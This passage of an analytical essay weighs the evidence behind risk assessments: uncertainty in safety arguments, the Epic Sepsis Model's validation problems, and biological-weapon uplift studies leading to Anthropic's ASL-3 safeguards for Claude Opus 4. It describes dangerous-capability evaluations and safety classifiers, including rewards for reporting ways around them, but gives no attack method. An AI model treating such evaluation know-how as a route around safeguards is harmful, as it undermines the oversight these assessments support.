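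Such flaws are common enough to matter. An analysis cited by Ord and colleagues estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though these were mostly slips in rounding or copying. These rates make it hard to believe that a complicated argument has only a one in a million chance of being wrong, though neither can be applied directly to a safety assessment.

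Particle physics provides an extreme case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind that figure is far greater. An earlier safety analysis, for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States, put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

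Two researchers found a flaw in the Brookhaven argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. The researchers corrected the argument and still concluded that the risk was tiny. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate estimate of the harm if the argument fails.

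Ord and colleagues acknowledge that greater uncertainty can in general mean that the risk is lower than stated, but when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. For a stated risk of 10%, correcting for this uncertainty may well make too little difference to matter. A second, independent argument for safety helps because both would have to fail. As with safety filters, the benefit is smaller if the same mistake would defeat both.

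### What a check is worth

Suppose that deploying an AI model would bring a gain of 10 units and that a failure would cause a loss of 2,000. The developer's assessors put the risk of failure at 0.1%. The expected loss is then 2 units (0.1% of 2,000), so deployment appears to have an expected net gain of 8.

Now suppose that the assessors' argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, and that the risk of failure is 5% if it is. The total risk is:

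0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

The expected cost rises to 11.8, and deployment is worth −1.8. The developer should not deploy on this evidence.

But suppose someone could check beforehand whether the argument holds. There is a 90% chance that it does, in which case the developer would deploy and expect to gain 8. If it doesn't, deploying would have an expected value of −90 (10 minus 5% of 2,000), so the developer would cancel and get 0. The expected value with the check is therefore 0.9 × 8, or 7.2. Without the check, the best choice was not to deploy, which is worth 0, so the check is worth 7.2.

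An executive who had seen only the 0.1% would think the check was worth nothing, because they would expect to deploy whatever it found. They would see only the delay and the expense. Ham was in a similar position when she worried that turning Columbia to face a camera would interrupt the crew's experiments. The executive would lose even more than 7.2 by skipping the check, because they would go ahead with a deployment worth −1.8 and end up 9 worse off on average than with the check.

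Real checks are imperfect but can still be useful. If this one missed half of all flaws and never raised a false alarm, it would be worth 2.7 (0.9 × 8 − 0.05 × 90).

The weak point of this reasoning is that somebody has to estimate the 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that probabilities of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement, and the same objection applies here. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, replies that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert opinion, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, but having to use such estimates doesn't make them more reliable.

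It is often easier to work backwards from the break-even point. In the example, deployment breaks even at a total risk of 0.5%, which corresponds to about an 8% chance that the argument is unsound. The executive only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 8%. Someone who learned that the assessors had applied a model to a case 400 times larger than any in its tests would surely put it above.

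This calculation also helps answer the worry that admitting uncertainty leads to paralysis. A rule against acting on doubtful arguments would forbid all action, because no argument is certain. Under the formula, acting can still be worthwhile. If the chance of a flaw were 5% instead of 10%, deployment would still be worth 3.1 without any check. Ord and colleagues give the extreme example of someone who worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Since there is no plausible way it could, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

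A related worry is that someone could block any project by claiming that it has a tiny chance of causing an enormous disaster, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* responds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Those claims are disputed, but the median forecaster's estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is also much too large to count as Pascal's mugging.

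### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts may also leave out uncertainty for fear of losing people's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether communicating uncertainty lowers trust, in four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain and a fifth on the BBC News website.

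In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence explaining that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with the single figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The small drop for the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the writers of the report was almost the same with the range (4.58) as with the single figure alone (4.55), but fell to 4.19 with the sentence.

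The next three experiments varied the amount of uncertainty, the format and the topic. The fourth used a nationally representative sample and a contested subject, migration from the EU. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they did not react differently from others to the uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues combined the results of all four experiments. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

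| Effect compared with giving no uncertainty | Range around a central figure | Explicit sentence without numbers |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range made people see the number as less certain, as intended, and reduced trust very little. But in the third experiment, giving a range with no central figure, or a figure followed by "±", reduced trust in the number more noticeably (d of about 0.35). Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it didn't make people notice any uncertainty either.

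In the BBC experiment, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real article about unemployment. Those who saw the rate given as 3.9% with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" considered it slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9% (d = 0.19). The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. The readers had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians, so they were a fairly receptive audience.

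Some of the same researchers later surveyed 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics and got a similar result (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*). They found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number but has no effect on trust in its source.

Other research is less reassuring. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* cites evidence that giving patients a range for a health risk can make the risk seem greater, reduce the credibility of whoever provides it and leave patients less satisfied with their decisions. People may well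 react more strongly to uncertainty about their own health than about unemployment. Admitting uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in any of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues.

These experiments support giving a range, and the Board thought the shuttle engineers should have given managers one. But a range calculated from Crater's tests would have shown only how much results varied for small debris, and could have made the analysis look more reliable than it was. The managers also needed to know that nobody had tested Crater on anything nearly as large as the foam that hit Columbia. Van der Bles and colleagues did not study how people react to information about the quality of the underlying evidence, and recommend it for future research.

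## The Epic Sepsis Model and the limits its users were not told

Columbia's managers never heard how small the debris in Crater's tests had been. Hospitals that adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, also relied on test results without knowing enough about the tests. NASA had only one flight to check its analysis against, but a large hospital treats thousands of patients a year and records who became ill, so researchers could count the model's mistakes.

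Sepsis is an extreme response to infection, and it damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing, so a reliable early warning would be very valuable.

### What buyers knew

Epic Systems sells the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. It released the sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model used a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 and alerted staff if the score reached a threshold, which Epic suggested setting between 5 and 8.

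According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a release from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. Here, it is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

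Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, as Kat Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The encounters came from only three health care organisations, which Epic did not name. For a buyer who wanted to know whether the model would work elsewhere, this was a small sample, because the number of organisations mattered more than the number of encounters.

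Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. The Michigan researchers who later tested it knew how Epic had defined sepsis, and their hospital was a customer, so other determined customers could presumably have found out too. But the model was proprietary, and hospitals were using it widely before outsiders had properly evaluated it.

### The 2021 test

Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the hospitalisations. The model's AUC was 0.63. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) summarises the data.

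At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), so its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases for which it raised an alert, was 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model was still better than chance, since flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the cases.

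Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics promptly. The model flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment it might have sped up.

### Why the results differed from Epic's

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, though billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Singh also objected that Epic had in effect built a model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. His team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic's AUC didn't measure what a hospital would want to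 know, which is a problem of construct validity.

The model also lacked external validity, because it worked much better in some hospitals than in others. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the original model at four health systems using a single definition of sepsis. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a difference nearly as large as that between Epic's best figure and Michigan's.

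The third cause, which researchers call label leakage, is harder to spot. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. A model that picks up such signs of suspicion can look accurate while giving doctors little new information. To measure this leakage, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The study evaluated the model three times, each time using the highest score a patient had received before a certain point.

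| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians ordered any treatment or test for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues counted only the scores from before these orders, the model predicted sepsis no better than chance.

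Label leakage doesn't account for the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Hospitals have less data on a patient early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell more (0.15 against 0.09), which suggests it did depend on doctors' suspicions, but much of the decline probably reflects the lack of early data. An order is also only a proxy for suspicion. A doctor who orders a blood culture may still be unsure, and an alert an hour later could be useful.

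### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic disputed the 2021 study. The company said the study used a low threshold suited to a rapid response team screening broadly, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms for attending physicians and nurses. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

The choice of threshold doesn't explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account, though Epic was right that hospitals need to choose one to suit their staff. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and the model already missed 67% of cases at that setting. Raising it would have made the model miss more. Flagging the 183 patients was a real benefit, but whether it justifies nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how much time each alert takes and whether staff start to ignore the alerts.

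After the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published on the model's positive effect on patients. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the model was used.

By then Epic had replaced the model with version 2, released in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the changes. Hospitals train the new version on their own patients, and it defines sepsis by the widely used Sepsis-3 clinical criteria, which are based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction, instead of by billing codes.

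Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It beat the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide. Leakage was also a much smaller problem. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

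The table shows the results at each health system. To calculate the share of alerts that were correct, Wong and colleagues set each threshold so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they included.

| Health system | AUC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | Median warning before sepsis criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 7.3 hours |
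| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 4.2 hours |

Most alerts were still false. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching only about 42% of the total.

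The health systems with the highest AUCs also got the shortest warnings. More of their patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, and such cases seem to be easier to predict. A short warning may come too late to change much. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases is a small sample, and recognizing sepsis in a case description is easier than noticing it on a busy ward.

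Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. The study therefore could not include patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who might have gained the most from a warning. It also did not measure whether version 2 saves lives.

The original model is still relevant. Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

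### Disclosure rules for clinical prediction software

The US has separate rules for clinical prediction software and general-purpose AI, and the main disclosure requirement for clinical prediction software is about to end. The requirement is part of HTI-1, a rule that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised to govern the records software it certifies. Healthcare Finance News reported that more than 96% of American hospitals use certified software.

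Since January 2025, developers who supply a predictive tool with certified software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on this rule, lists sepsis alerts among the tools covered. The required information includes the tool's intended use, its known risks and limits, its training data, how its developer validated it and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists out-of-scope uses as another required item. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

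In October 2026, ONC finalised another rule, HTI-5, which removes the disclosure and risk-management requirements. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. Until then, the old requirements formally remain in force.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that complying discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the main readers were the hospital teams who buy software and oversee its safety. This seems right, since a nurse responding to an alert has no use for a description of training data. Nonalgorithmic also notes that many of these tools fall outside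 the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule to cover them.

The effect of the disclosures is less clear. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 eight months after the requirement began, despite several published studies showing poor results. Some may have tested it locally and been satisfied, or lacked the staff to train version 2. Such information helps a hospital only if somebody there has the time and authority to act on it.

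### What a buyer could have decided

Epic did not print three facts about the model beside its AUC: Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset from clinicians' own actions, it had tested the model at only three organisations, and nobody independent had validated the model.

A hospital that wanted early warnings would have seen from the definition that the AUC did not measure how early the model flagged sepsis. It could have asked Epic to recalculate the AUC using only scores from before treatment, and kept the alerts off until it had an answer. A cancer centre could have asked whether any of the three organisations treated similar patients. If none did, it would have had good reason to wait for results from a comparable hospital.

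Because the model lacked independent validation, any hospital would have had reason to run it silently first, recording scores without showing them to staff. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month during the 2021 study. With that many cases and a true sensitivity of 33%, a one-month trial would usually measure sensitivity at between 27% and 39%, so the hospital would have learned that the model missed most cases before any alerts interrupted nurses. A small hospital would need a longer trial, and someone would have to establish which patients really had sepsis. After the trial, the hospital could have rejected the model or limited its alerts to a team with time to check them.

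Once HTI-5 takes effect, hospitals that want this information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends that the purchase contract require the 31 items at the start and again with every update. Hospitals would still need a local trial of version 2 even if they received all 31 items, because each hospital that trains the model on its own patients ends up with a slightly different model that nobody else has tested.

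## Biological-risk tests and what they show about real harm

Nobody can check a test of biological risk against real outcomes the way a hospital can check its sepsis model, by counting its sepsis patients and seeing how many the model flagged. The harm in question is an attack with a biological weapon by people who could not have managed it without AI, and there is no series of such attacks to compare with predictions. Assessors therefore have to measure proxies, most of which are only distantly related to an attack.

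Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what an AI safety test measured and which claims that supports. A person who can't name the capital of Laos may still pick it out of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, so a correct answer on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that they knew it. Similarly, a model that spots errors planted in published laboratory protocols may be no help to someone whose experiment has failed.

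The important question is whether a model makes an attack more likely. Concluding that it does from a high test score requires three assumptions: that a model that answers questions well can also help with laboratory work, that this help is enough for a novice to succeed, and that more successful novices would lead to more attacks.

Much of the evidence comes from uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions at a computer. Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, as did an Amazon-led team in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Only *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on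 Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested a large number of novices in a laboratory.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Novices | Accuracy on biology questions | about 5% | over 17% | 4.16 in the odds (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Score for a written plan | 25% | 42% | 1.70 (not given) |
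| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | Score for a written plan | 25% | 63% | 2.53 (not given) |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology only | 139 in three groups | Expert ratings of a written plan | – | – | No material uplift |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 in two groups | Completing the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The ratios fall as the work gets closer to a real laboratory. The studies used different models and tasks, so the proxy may not be the only reason.

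### From a test score to useful help

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The experts averaged only 22.1% on this test, the Virology Capabilities Test.

Most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge are saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer register improvement. The research group Epoch AI counted the virology test as an exception, but Anthropic treated it as saturated in May 2025 because its previous model had already beaten the experts' average. Both positions make sense. The test could still rank models, but it could no longer show that a model knew less than an expert, which is what Anthropic needed it to show.

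In *LLM Novice Uplift*, novices with access to models scored 27.7% on the virology test, against 5.1% for those with only the internet. This is good evidence that beginners can get some correct answers from a model. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a smaller factor of about 3.5.

Laboratory work also involves deciding what to do next, which current models are weaker at. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five models the records that real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories had at 20 decision points. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria for a good decision (95% interval 34% to 48%) and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5% (33% to 49%). The models did better with a one-sentence hint, so they often had the knowledge but failed to use it. A novice would not know what hint to give. However, the test involved no human users, and a model that meets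 two-fifths of an expert's criteria might still greatly help someone who would meet none.

Tests that grade written plans come closer to measuring real harm, because a person has to turn the model's answers into something usable. Gupta and colleagues had 45 people write a biological plan without AI and then revise it with AI, while 45 others worked only without it and 49 had it from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans, but those plans were not materially better than plans written with a search engine. A test of the model's output alone would have missed the second result. An earlier RAND study, with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, also found no significant difference (p = 0.64).

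Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 found a much larger gain, but every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic called such text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, which also involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

### Novices in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges). Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but received only safety training. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

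The researchers had preregistered completion of the three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed them, as did five of the 76 without access. The available models included o3, which had outperformed 94% of the experts.

Other measures were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

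The study measured whether beginners with access to mid-2025 models completed simplified tasks within eight weeks in a laboratory someone else had equipped. Its results support the claim that those models did not transform what a novice could do in that setting, but not that they were no help.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an earlier eight-person pilot that also found no evidence of uplift. All the participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on the basic procedures. When nearly everyone succeeds, it is hard to detect any benefit from AI. The trial by Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem.

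### Why the null result does not settle the matter

Nine people in total completed the core tasks. If two more in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 means the data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rate they actually saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result was therefore 64% likely even if models doubled the odds, and about 95% likely if they had no effect. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and who learned only that the result was not significant, should end up at about 60% for no effect:

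0.95 / (0.95 + 0.64) ≈ 0.60

That is a small shift in probability from an eight-week trial with 153 people. The trial is more informative about large effects. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, and for an effect of that size the same calculation gives a 78% probability of no effect.

The age of the models matters at least as much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with a planning step at the computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. Twelve people finished the task, which is 41% of those 29 but only 21% of the original 56. The original count had made it look as if a lack of manual skill had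 stopped the other 44.

Many of the failures therefore came before the hands-on work, and the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. They call the 41% a possible maximum, and it is probably somewhat too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at the hands-on work. Still, if bad advice was a large part of the problem, a result from mid-2025 is a poor guide to what novices could do with a model from late 2026.

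Researchers also disagree about how much of a barrier manual skill is. Biosecurity specialists often cite tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term covers both routine techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, and expert judgement, which takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse mainly require routine techniques. The novice trial partially supports their view. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge, but very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

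The trial may also overstate the danger in some respects. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### From the laboratory to an attack

No experiment can test the last inference. Gupta and colleagues point out that nobody can let participants carry out their plans, so the experts who rated each plan's chance of success were making projections.

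Only forecasts link the results of these tests to real harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future repeat of the novice trial that found a fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The likelihood could rise less than the uplift if AI helps only some of the people who might cause an outbreak. For example, if those people account for a quarter of today's risk and AI multiplies their part by five, the total risk doubles (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2).

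The forecasters' answers converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates. They may have converged because they had better information, or only because they copied one another. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction forecasts applies here too. Anthropic had no firmer basis for its own estimates when it assessed Claude Opus 4. It wrote that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

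### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, before most of this evidence existed, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models that reach certain capability thresholds. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

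Anthropic explained in its announcement that it must also apply the higher standard to a model if it has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a model with ordinary safeguards. At NASA, by contrast, the engineers had to prove that Columbia was in danger before they could get their photographs.

The system card accordingly distinguishes two kinds of test. A rule-out test is one that a model without the dangerous capability should fail, so a low enough score shows that the model is below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder and shows that the model has crossed it. Some tests had a line for each purpose:

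| Test | Low enough to reassure | High enough to alarm | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in written plans | 2.8× or less | 5× or more | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| First virology task | below 50% | above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Second virology task | below 50% | above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |

Reaching a decision from these results takes judgment. Claude Opus 4 scored on the reassuring side of the line for written plans and on the alarming side for one virology task. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored between the reassuring and alarming lines on both virology tasks, and Anthropic still concluded that it was below the threshold. The company also relied on outside experts who had questioned the models at length. These experts reported substantially increased risk from Claude Opus 4 in some parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, though the model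 still made critical errors.

Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for the stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and applied them only to Claude Opus 4. The safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

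Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states unusually plainly that the company had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards, was still evaluating the question, and might remove them if they proved unnecessary. Anthropic activated them partly because it wanted them in place before a model clearly needed them and expected to improve them through use. The system card lists open questions, including how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. It omits some thresholds and results that Anthropic considered too sensitive to publish, although the company shared the complete assessment with its outside testers.

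### What "cannot rule out" means

An assessor who "cannot rule out" a risk has evidence compatible with it being either above the threshold for finding a risk or below it. The phrase describes the assessor's knowledge, and by itself it doesn't indicate whether the probability is 2% or 60%.

The written-plan trial shows how a result below the line can still leave the matter open. The average scores were 25% ± 13% without AI and 63% ± 13% with Claude Opus 4. Suppose that ±13 is the standard deviation among nine people in each group, which is the interpretation that makes the trial look most precise. The standard error of each average is then 13/√9, or about 4.3 points, and the relative error of the ratio is roughly:

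√((4.3/25)² + (4.3/63)²) ≈ 0.185

The 95% interval runs from 1.8 to 3.6, found by dividing and multiplying 2.53 by e^(1.96 × 0.185), or about 1.44. The threshold for a reassuring result, 2.8, is well inside that interval. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same method gives 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below the threshold. If ±13 implies a less precise estimate, for example because it is a standard error, both intervals include 2.8.

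The trial could not have produced a finding of danger either. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans from everyone in the AI group would have been an uplift of only 4×, below the 5× threshold. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means the difference between the two scores, the trial could have shown at most 0.75. The absence of a finding of danger is therefore not reassuring.

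### The case for acting and the case against

The argument for acting rests mainly on the difference between the two possible mistakes. Unnecessary safeguards cost money, slow the model slightly and block some legitimate questions, and a developer can remove them. A successful attack with a contagious agent could kill a great many people, and nothing could reverse it. If safeguards cost c and would prevent a share r of a loss L, they are worth having whenever the probability p of that loss satisfies:

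p > c / (r × L)

With invented figures of 1 for the cost, a half for the share prevented and 10,000 for the loss, the break-even probability is 0.02%. A developer in that position does not need to know whether the risk is 1% or 20%, because both are well above break-even.

Waiting for a clear answer would also have taken a long time. The laboratory trial finished three months after the release, and its results came out six months after that. This delay is an example of the evidence dilemma for a single product. Some researchers thought the danger already existed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued from examples that existing models could guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

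The strongest objection is that a rule requiring action whenever a risk cannot be ruled out would apply to almost every capable model. A trial of about 20 people could not rule out a 0.02% risk from Claude Sonnet 4, for example, and Anthropic released it without the extra safeguards. In practice, somebody has to judge how much doubt is too much, and the phrase "cannot rule out" obscures that judgement. Anthropic would have made it easier to examine by publishing even a rough range for the probability that the model was over the threshold.

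The classifiers also sometimes block ordinary questions from biologists who pose no danger. Anthropic offers exemptions to vetted users, but researchers outside established institutions may find them harder to get. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard.

Later evidence makes the safeguards look somewhat less urgent for this model. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the novice trial, and participants who used those models completed the core tasks no more often than the others. That doesn't make the decision a mistake, since the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect and Anthropic had to decide without its results. In September 2025, Anthropic still described the safeguards as precautionary. In hindsight, the better argument for them is probably that the company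 had a working system by the time it released more capable models.

### How other developers worded their doubt

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared seven companies and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic.

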